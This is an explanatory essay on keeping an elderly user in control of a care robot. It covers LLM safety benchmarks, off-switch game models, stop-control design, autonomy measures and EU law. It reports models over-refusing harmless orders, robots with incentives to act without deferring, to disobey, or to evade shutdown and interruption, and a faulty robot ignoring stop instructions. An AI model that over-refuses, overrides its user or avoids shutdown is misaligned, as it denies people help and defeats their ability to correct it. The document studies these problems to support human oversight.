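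In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. They gave each model 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, with a range from 6.3% to 98.1%. Newer models were generally safer, though still not reliable. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones were also generally safer. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights.

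Models were less likely to refuse orders that sounded plausible, such as changing the settings on a medical device, than openly destructive ones. Another language model scored the responses, and the researchers checked 45 of them by hand.

A robot could score perfectly on harmful orders by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each order in a harmless form. The models wrongly refused 11.9% of these on average. At that rate, if Joan gave twenty orders a day, her robot would wrongly refuse two or three. The real number would probably be lower, because the harmless test orders closely resembled harmful ones, while most of hers would be ordinary requests, such as making tea. Across all the models, safety and needless refusal were unrelated, but within the Claude and Gemini families, the versions that refused more harmful orders also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

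Reminding models to be responsible did little. For the 17 least safe models, it reduced violations from 90.1% to 84.6%. One of them went from refusing 7% of harmless orders to 96.3%, which would make it useless as a helper. So a designer shouldn't rely on the language model alone. Some limits, such as a ban on gripping a person who hasn't agreed to it, belong in separate software that checks every plan before the robot's arm moves.

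### The last word

Even a robot that judges orders well will sometimes do things the user doesn't want. In 2006, Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas proposed that people should have the last word over technology. Under this principle, a robot can still act before Joan says anything, for example by turning off a tap she has left running, as long as she can turn it on again.

Orpwood's smart home for a man with dementia let him turn the taps and the cooker back on, and it called the staff only if he left the flat. It also helped him without taking anything over. When he got out of bed at night, a light came on in the toilet and a voice prompted him to go there.

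The man didn't have to prove that he could make good decisions before he overrode the system. That was reasonable, because a needless shut-off delayed him only a moment and a running tap could flood the room. But someone may turn the cooker back on and forget it again, so an override should normally cancel only the present shut-off and leave the protection in place for the next time. If Joan is simmering stock all afternoon, she needs to be able to set a longer limit, or she will have to override the shut-off every half hour.

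Being able to override the robot isn't always enough. If it throws away a letter, Joan can't get the letter back by cancelling the job an hour later, so the robot should ask before it does anything she can't reverse. Her control should also be limited when other people are at risk. For example, she shouldn't be able to insist on running a bath that is flooding the flat below.

The right to make the final decision also means little if people can't use the robot's controls. Paro, the robotic seal, had a switch, but users couldn't find it. A hidden switch is a nuisance at worst on a fur-covered toy, but it is dangerous on a robot that is gripping someone's sleeve.

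Sometimes users can find the off switch but depend on the robot too much to use it. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found both the hope that robots will make people less dependent on others and the worry that people will come to depend on the technology instead. If Joan's fall alarm is part of the robot, she loses it whenever she switches the robot off for some privacy. If the alarm were a separate device, she could switch the robot off and keep the alarm on.

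### Why a robot might leave its switch alone

Joan can cut the power to today's robots by pressing a well-placed button. But a more capable robot might work around the button, for example by staying out of her reach. Even without a survival instinct, a robot that chooses whatever best achieves its goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish the job once it is off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would do better to leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure how good the action would be for her, while she knows.

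Suppose the robot is about to clear the papers off Joan's table. There is a 0.6 chance that this is worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −20 because she needs one of the letters. Being off is worth 0. The expected values are:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for Joan: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because Joan allows the good action and blocks the bad one. In general, if U is the value of the action to her, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average after replacing every bad outcome with zero. This is at least as much as the robot would get by acting, which is worth E[U], or by switching off, which is worth 0. So if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never gains by disabling its switch. If the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting is strictly better.

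The result depends on the robot treating Joan's decision as evidence about what she wants. If it treated her use of the switch as a random event, it would have no reason to wait for her.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose Joan chooses wrongly 20% of the time, and the robot is 95% sure the action is good. Acting has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. If the robot waits for her decision, she allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.4. The robot now does better by acting without waiting for her decision.

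| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Switches itself off | Waits, and Joan never errs | Waits, and Joan errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With these payoffs and this error rate, acting is better than waiting once the robot is more than about 89% sure. A robot that is 95% sure should still wait if Joan errs less than about 9.5% of the time. So whether the robot defers depends on how certain it is and how often it expects her to err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain.

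A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. By their formula, someone who wrongly blocks the +10 action 20% of the time would wrongly allow the −20 action only about 6% of the time. That raises the value of waiting to about 7.5, which is still less than 8.5.

This closely resembles the argument for paternalism. The robot overrides Joan because it is confident about what is good for her and expects her to get it wrong, which is roughly why Conly would ban cigarettes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. They add that this clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. It doesn't apply to Joan either, because her unsteadiness affects her balance and not her judgement.

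The robot's 95% is only its own estimate. If it is right only 60% of the time, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 3.2, so its overconfidence leaves Joan worse off by an average of 5.2 each time it acts. The robot also needs a way to recognise her mistakes. When she chooses the herring over a low-salt soup, it can't tell from the choice alone whether she has made an error or just cares more about flavour than its designers do. If it counts every such choice as an error, it will lower its estimate of her reliability and have more and more reason to ignore her.

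The payoffs also don't include the value of deciding for oneself. In the example, acting beats waiting by only 1.1. If having the final say is worth more than that to Joan, the robot should wait, even though she is wrong one time in five.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty about what the user wants makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Joan wouldn't keep a robot that asked her about every small choice. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

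### When each of them knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the robot knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

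| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the person's best plan is to say no on the old version and yes on the new one, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The robot does better if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even a robot with entirely good aims, helping a perfectly rational person, can have a reason to act without asking her.

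They also found that giving the person more information, or letting her and the robot exchange a limited amount, sometimes makes the robot defer less. But if the robot can tell her everything it has observed, she can make the decision alone with no loss. That is a reason for the robot in Joan's kitchen to show her the cracked chair leg and let her decide, instead of acting on it.

### What full obedience costs

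A designer might avoid these problems by making the robot do exactly as it is told, but the robot may then serve its user less well. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that obeys every order with one that uses a person's orders to estimate what she wants, then acts on that estimate. If she sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, and the robot's model of her is right, the second robot serves her better on average, but only because it sometimes disobeys. As it learns, it follows fewer of her orders, until eventually it follows only those that best serve her preferences.

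For example, Joan may ask for the blue cup when she means the green one she always uses. An obedient robot brings the blue cup, while a robot that has learned her habits brings the green one, which may please her.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. For example, if Joan's robot considers salt and calories but not the fact that herring reminds her of her husband, it will treat her order as a mistake. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant things erred towards obedience and still did well.

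They suggest that the robot start by obeying every order and check whether its model would have led it to the same actions. If the model would often have led it to different ones, something is probably missing from the model, and the robot should keep obeying. They advise aiming eventually for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience for now.

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such a check can fail. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly, yet choose the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could ignore that instruction forever.

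Carey's main example is a robot with a 10% chance of a programming error that makes it count a loss as a gain. The loss matters to half of the people it might serve, so 5% of the time someone loses 50. This average loss of 2.5 outweighs the robot's gains, which can never exceed 2. Letting the person tell it to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty robot is certain that carrying on is better. If programmers make it obey the shutdown instruction whatever it calculates, the person can gain 0.9 on average, because she gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one she has shut down.

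Even this fails if the faulty robot can avoid situations where she could give the instruction. Carey therefore wants a shutdown module that is small, simple and open to rigorous checking, and a robot with no incentive to remove or evade it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers one way to avoid that incentive, which is to give the robot several separate goals in strict order, with those protecting the off switch ahead of the task.

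Joan's robot can interpret "bring me the cup" in light of what it knows about her, and ask if it is unsure, but it should take "stop" literally. Stopping when she didn't mean it would only delay her tea, but carrying on when she did could hurt her.

### An override Joan can use

The user has to be able to reach a stop control wherever the robot might be holding, blocking or feeding her. A button on the robot's back is no use if she is in front of it and its gripper is holding her sleeve. She needs at least two ways to stop it, such as a spoken word and a large, light button that she wears, because on some days she may be hoarse or her hands may be weak. Both should work without an internet connection. If someone is steering the robot remotely and the connection fails, the robot should stop safely by itself.

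Joan also has to understand what the control does. "Stop" should mean the same thing every day, and the robot should confirm it in a few words, such as "I've stopped. The tea is on the table." A visitor should be able to stop it without a password. "Off" should turn off the camera and microphone as well as the wheels, and a light or shutter should let her check. The robot should then stay off, so her daughter should not be able to restart it from a phone.

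Using the override mustn't put her at any other disadvantage. The robot shouldn't report each press to her daughter, become slower to help, or ask her to justify herself. The manufacturer also has to make sure that the robot doesn't learn to avoid her. If training counts every interrupted errand as a failure, the robot might learn to start jobs when she is out of the room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible remedy from Orseau and Armstrong, who found conditions under which some learning methods reach the same result as they would have without interruptions.

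Finally, stopping must be safe in the middle of a task. Cutting the power is right for a robot that is rolling towards her, but not for an arm that would then go limp and drop hot tea in her lap. The right response depends on what it is doing:

| What the robot is doing | What it should do when Joan says "stop" |
|---|---|
| Rolling towards her | Brake and stay where it is |
| Carrying hot tea | Stand still, keep the cup level, and ask where to put it |
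| Holding a spoon near her mouth | Draw the spoon back slowly, away from her face |
| Blocking her way | Move aside |
| Gripping her sleeve to hold her back | Let go at once |
| Supporting her weight as she stands up | Stop lifting, but hold her steady until she is seated or has hold of something |

The cases in the last two rows could look almost the same to the robot, since in both it is holding an unsteady woman who wants it to stop. If it guesses wrong, it either drops her or restrains her. Joan should have a separate command, "let go", which releases her even when the robot calculates that she might fall. If she says it while the arm is taking her weight, the robot can warn her and lower her towards the chair as it releases her, but it can't treat the risk of a fall as a reason to keep holding her.

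## Testing the robot and checking it against standards and law

A "let go" command can work perfectly in a laboratory and fail in Joan's kitchen because the radio is on, her voice is hoarse, or she doesn't like using the command. A company that says Joan is in control of its robot should be able to show that she is, but researchers haven't settled on a way to measure a user's control.

### What researchers have measured

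In *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) searched five databases for studies that measured people's autonomy or sense of agency when interacting with a robot. They found 728 records but only 22 suitable studies, published between 2011 and early 2024. Fourteen of these used only questionnaires, four used only a timing task, one used both, and three used interviews.

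The questionnaires on autonomy mostly draw on self-determination theory and cover topics such as choice and being oneself. The timing task measures "intentional binding", people's tendency to perceive a shorter gap between an action and its result when the action was their own. Suppose Joan presses a button, hears a tone 400 milliseconds later, and judges the gap to be 310 milliseconds. When the press is simulated without her, she judges the same gap to be 390. Researchers would take the 80-millisecond difference as a sign of agency.

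The main advantage of a test like this over a questionnaire is that Joan can't easily flatter the robot. But the test measures only the immediate link between an action and its effect, so a button could score well even if it only postponed a reminder she never wanted. No study in the review connected the two kinds of measure, so it is still unknown whether people need to feel in control of their actions to feel autonomous.

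The results are mixed. In two experiments, people felt less agency doing a task with a robot than doing it alone. In another, people's sense of agency was the same whether a robot or a person gave them instructions, and highest when nobody did. Offering choices made no clear difference with one learning companion. But a robot in an educational game for children with diabetes increased their autonomy by offering choices, acknowledging their moods and using situations from their own lives.

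People near a delivery robot felt more agency when it displayed the path it was about to take, but less when it displayed the path it predicted they would take, because they felt pressure to follow that path even though nobody had asked them to. A robot that moves around Joan's kitchen should therefore show her its own path rather than the one it predicts she will take.

Glawe and colleagues found no clear trend for any of the factors they examined, and the way autonomy was measured may partly explain this. Only two of the 22 studies used the same questionnaire, and four relied on a single question. Most of the research involved short tasks, with very little evidence about long-term use in real life. The review also left out robots that work only under a person's control, including some assistive arms. None of the studies measured autonomy by counting how often a robot accepted a refusal.

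### Why a satisfied user may have lost control

One questionnaire in the review, for hotel and restaurant robots, included the statement "The service robot gives me various options and choices." Joan might agree strongly because she chose the robot's voice and the time of her reminders, even if she has stopped cooking since it arrived.

The METUX framework, which Glawe and colleagues use to sort the studies, helps explain how both can be true. It separates six areas in which technology can affect people's needs: the decision to adopt it, its interface, the task, the wider behaviour it supports, the user's life as a whole, and society. Someone can gain autonomy in one area and lose it in another. Most of the questionnaires covered the interface or the task, often without making clear which, so they would not capture the cooking.

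Joan may also be satisfied because she likes the robot. The HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy* describes research on a companion robot for people drinking alone, who were more likely to follow its suggestions when it was engaging than when it tried to moderate their drinking. If an engaging robot makes people both happier and more compliant, a company can't use high satisfaction to show that its users are making their own decisions.

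Some unhappy users will be missing from the results because they left the trial. Suppose 20 people start, 8 return the robot, and the other 12 rate their control at an average of 4.5 out of 5. If the 8 who left would have rated theirs at 2, the average for all 20 would be 3.5 (12 × 4.5 + 8 × 2, divided by 20). Someone who has never tried to refuse the robot may also rate her control highly without knowing what would happen if she did.

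Dissatisfaction can also mislead, since Joan might be furious with a robot that always does as she tells it but keeps dropping jars. Asking whether she is satisfied is still worthwhile, as long as nobody treats her answer as a measure of how much control she has.

### What behaviour and home trials add

An assessor can also look at what Joan does and how the robot responds. Each of the obvious measures has a weakness:

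| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Whether she feels in control | She may like the robot, expect little, or not know who can change its settings |
| Refusals honoured | Whether "no" works | The robot's log leaves out refusals it didn't recognise |
| Overrides used | Whether she can stop it in practice | A low number may mean that it rarely errs, or that she can't find the button |
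| Settings changed | Whether she adapts it to her life | Her daughter may have made the changes |
| Months at home | Whether her habits and relationships change | Illness or the season may be responsible, and few people take part |

The robot's log can leave out refusals that the robot failed to detect. Suppose the log shows that Joan said "stop" 48 times and the robot stopped every time. If an observer heard her say it 60 times, the robot missed 12 and obeyed 80% of the time, not 100%. An assessor therefore needs a separate record for at least part of the trial, such as an observer's notes or a recording that Joan has agreed to.

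A low number of overrides is easier to interpret if the assessor sometimes asks Joan to stop the robot during an ordinary task. If she can do it easily, the low number probably means she rarely needed to override the robot. The arm's software can also record the angle between her command and the actual movement, which shows disagreement as it happens.

Only a long trial can reveal slow changes, such as lost skills or fewer visitors. It can also uncover practical faults, as it did for the man when reflections from his forehead interfered with his feeding robot. But a trial in a few homes can't show how often a rare failure occurs. The most dangerous functions need hundreds of tests before the robot goes into anyone's home.

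### Choosing what to look for

The HRI Value Compass can help an assessor list concerns before measuring anything. To build it, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025, *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*) drew a list of values from 43 papers on robots in healthcare, education and homes. They had two focus groups of technology ethicists revise the list, then tried out the resulting website in a pilot study. Researchers in North America or Western Europe wrote all 43 papers, so the list may miss concerns that matter more elsewhere.

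The guide covers physical control under "agency" and hidden influence under "autonomy", as the ethicists recommended. An assessor who reads only the page on autonomy could therefore overlook physical control, such as a robot blocking a door.

The guide's rule on physical control is that a robot should never constrain or force the user. In research it cites on choosing rules for care robots, participants rejected physical restraint outright, even when it was meant to help, but accepted repeated prompts, such as reminders to take medicine. These responses fit the order of the intervention ladder.

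But people who accept a rule about reminders may feel differently once they hear them every day, like the man in New Hampshire who tired of being told about his shoes. An absolute ban on restraint would also stop the robot from holding Joan back from a car she hadn't seen, or from blocking the chair at her request. The finding is better used to set a default that keeps restraint off unless she asks for it. Any emergency exception needs its own justification and tests.

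### A test plan for Joan's robot

The tests could take place in three stages. Engineers would first try the stop controls on a dummy, including with the network down. A dozen or so people like Joan, including people with weak hands and quiet voices, would then use the robot under supervision. Finally, people in several homes would use it for six months, after the assessor had spent a fortnight recording each person's usual routine without it.

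The thresholds below are illustrative, and no standard sets them. If a result falls between "pass" and "fail", the manufacturer should fix the problem and repeat the test.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop", by voice and by button, 300 times each | Stops safely every time | Any miss |
| "Let go" while the gripper holds a sleeve, 300 times | Opens every time | Any miss |
| Reminders that the user has clearly refused | Drops the subject at least 98% of the time | Less than 95% |
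| Unannounced requests to stop the robot at home | User manages it within five seconds at least 9 times in 10 | Fewer than 8 in 10 |
| Attempts from a relative's or the manufacturer's account to turn on blocking | All fail, and the user hears about them | Any succeeds |
| Changing three settings that matter to her, after a month | Does all three without help | Does none or one |
| Ordinary requests that the robot wrongly refuses | No more than 1 in 100 | More than 3 in 100 |
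| Outings, visits and things she does for herself, after six months | No drop that she regrets | A drop of a fifth or more that she regrets |
| Private interview | She can describe refusing something without trouble afterwards | She is afraid to refuse, or thinks she can't |

The reason for running 300 tests is that a stop command that failed 1% of the time would pass all of them only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 tests without a failure are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Thirty tests without a failure would be compatible with a rate of nearly 10%.

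Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. If Joan stopped the robot five times a day, it would ignore her about once every 20 days. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. That much testing is reasonable for a gripper that can hold a person.

The robot should have to pass every test. Someone who doesn't work for the manufacturer should do the interviews, without Joan's daughter in the room. Joan should be able to leave the trial at any time without losing any care she had before it.

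### The ban on harmful manipulation

A manufacturer could ignore this plan and still sell its robot legally. The European Union makes Europe's main rules on AI and machines, and they bind companies that sell in the EU. If Joan lives in England, these rules protect her only indirectly, if a company sells the same model in both places.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5 bans selling or using an AI system that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept these bans and added others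 on sexual images, effective 2 December.

The ban is narrow because it requires significant harm. A robot that frightened Joan into handing over her savings could well break it. One that made her feel guilty until she took her blood pressure tablet probably wouldn't, since the tablet is likely to do her good. One that pestered her into giving £20 to charity probably wouldn't either. The ban also doesn't cover open force, because a robot that says it will block the chair and then does so hasn't deceived or manipulated her.

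### Human oversight, postponed and moved

Article 14 of the Act is closer to what Joan needs. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override or reverse their output, and halt them safely with a stop button or something similar. However, these abilities are meant for the people assigned to oversee the system, who in a care home could be the staff. A robot might therefore satisfy the article with a stop button that the person it is holding can't use.

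The duty doesn't apply to anyone yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for some systems, but the European Union postponed it, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The new date depends on how the law classifies the robot:

- **Machinery.** Article 14 won't apply directly. The amendment moved machinery to a list of products that are regulated mainly through their own laws. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.
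- **A medical device.** If its AI is high-risk, Article 14 applies directly from 2 August 2028.
- **A robot that reads emotions.** The Act has a separate list of high-risk uses that includes emotion recognition. A robot that judged Joan's mood from her face could fall under Article 14 from 2 December 2027.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the treatment of machinery for leaving a gap in safety rules, and attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the industry. The amendment requires the new rules to give a consistent level of protection, so the gap should be temporary if the Commission finishes them on time. Delays elsewhere are a reason for caution. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the high-risk standards and had published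 only one of them, on quality management.

A robot's AI can fall outside the high-risk rules if it isn't a "safety component". The amendment narrowed this term to parts that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance doesn't count, unless its failure would be dangerous. Software that stops Joan from climbing seems to qualify, because it is meant to prevent injury. A reminder to take tablets looks like user assistance, but it might still count because a fault could lead to a double dose. Even a safety component is high-risk under this route only if an outside body must also assess the product.

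For high-risk AI in machinery, the amendment lists the few articles of the Act that still apply, and Article 5, which contains the manipulation ban, isn't among them. Taken literally, the amendment would leave the ban in place for a robot's low-risk functions but not its high-risk ones. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, and a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that reading.

The Act also places few duties on families. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that people who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties of professional users. Joan's daughter would therefore have no oversight duties under the Act, though a care home could.

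### Machines that act by themselves

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (latest consolidated version, 2026), replaces a 2006 directive. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that the regulation still starts to apply on 20 January 2027, so the directive still applies in December 2026. Both laws exclude many electrical household appliances, which other EU laws cover, so the maker of a home robot first has to establish which rules apply to the robot.

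The new regulation includes requirements for machines that learn and act with some autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time to keep them safe. Where relevant, the machines must respond to people appropriately and communicate what they are about to do in a way their operators can understand. Designers must consider the psychological stress of working near a machine as well as the risk of injury.

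These rules would help Joan if the robot swung its arm outside its working area or rolled towards her without warning. They help less if the manufacturer has defined "keeping the user off chairs" as one of its tasks, because a robot that blocks her is then doing what it was designed to do. The duty to communicate could require the robot to tell her it is going to block her, but it doesn't give her the right to refuse.

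### Voluntary standards

Companies can also follow technical standards, which aren't laws but may help them show that a product is safe. ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots like Joan's. Its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is due to replace the 2014 edition but was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft covers robots for personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people, but excludes industrial and medical uses. It should help an assessor decide whether a grip could injure Joan, but not whether the robot should have gripped her at all.

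IEEE's draft standard on nudging, P7008, is titled *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*. The project was started in June 2017, and the standard was still unapproved in August 2026. It sets out how organisations should design, monitor and evaluate systems that influence behaviour "by subtle means", and requires them to document their efforts to prevent harm. An assessor could already ask for such documents, for example to see why the robot puts the tablet beside Joan's teacup. But even good documents wouldn't prove that Joan can refuse, and the standard isn't aimed at a robot that holds her sleeve.

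A second draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), offers guidelines and requirements for nudges that use AI. It treats these as a kind of digital nudge, so it may suit a message on a screen better than a physical nudge such as a pill left on a saucer.

### What a gentle robot can get away with

The table shows where each rule stood in early December 2026, or at the latest date given, and what it would do for Joan.

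| Rule | Status | Interventions it reaches | Interventions it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Deceptive or manipulative advice and nudges that cause significant harm | Milder pressure, open refusals, open restraint |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028; reaches machinery only through other rules | Any intervention by a high-risk system, by requiring human oversight | Systems that aren't high-risk; may give control to staff instead of the user |
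| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027; AI requirements due by August 2028 | Unsafe or unexpected movements, including during restraint | Advice, and safe restraint that is part of the robot's task |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current; revision a final draft in June 2026 | Dangerous contact, including a grip that is too strong | Whether the user agreed to the contact |
| IEEE P7008 | Unapproved draft in August 2026 | Nudges and other subtle influence | Physical restraint |

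The robot could meet the physical safety rules and still limit Joan's freedom. Suppose it rolls slowly up to the kitchen chair, announces that it is going to stay there, and parks without touching her. It hasn't hurt her, moved unexpectedly or deceived her, and its engineers could have documented every movement well. But it could keep her from using the chair to reach her top shelf for the rest of the afternoon, and a stop button that halts the wheels would leave it parked in the way.

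Mental capacity law may also help Joan, because it limits when a carer may restrain someone, and national laws on assault or false imprisonment might apply if the robot held her or shut her in. But these laws are more likely to help after the event, and she would have to complain or find someone to do it for her. A care provider can get more protection in advance by writing the tests into its purchase contract. The contract could require the robot to move aside when the user tells it to, and let the provider return every unit if an update changes that.
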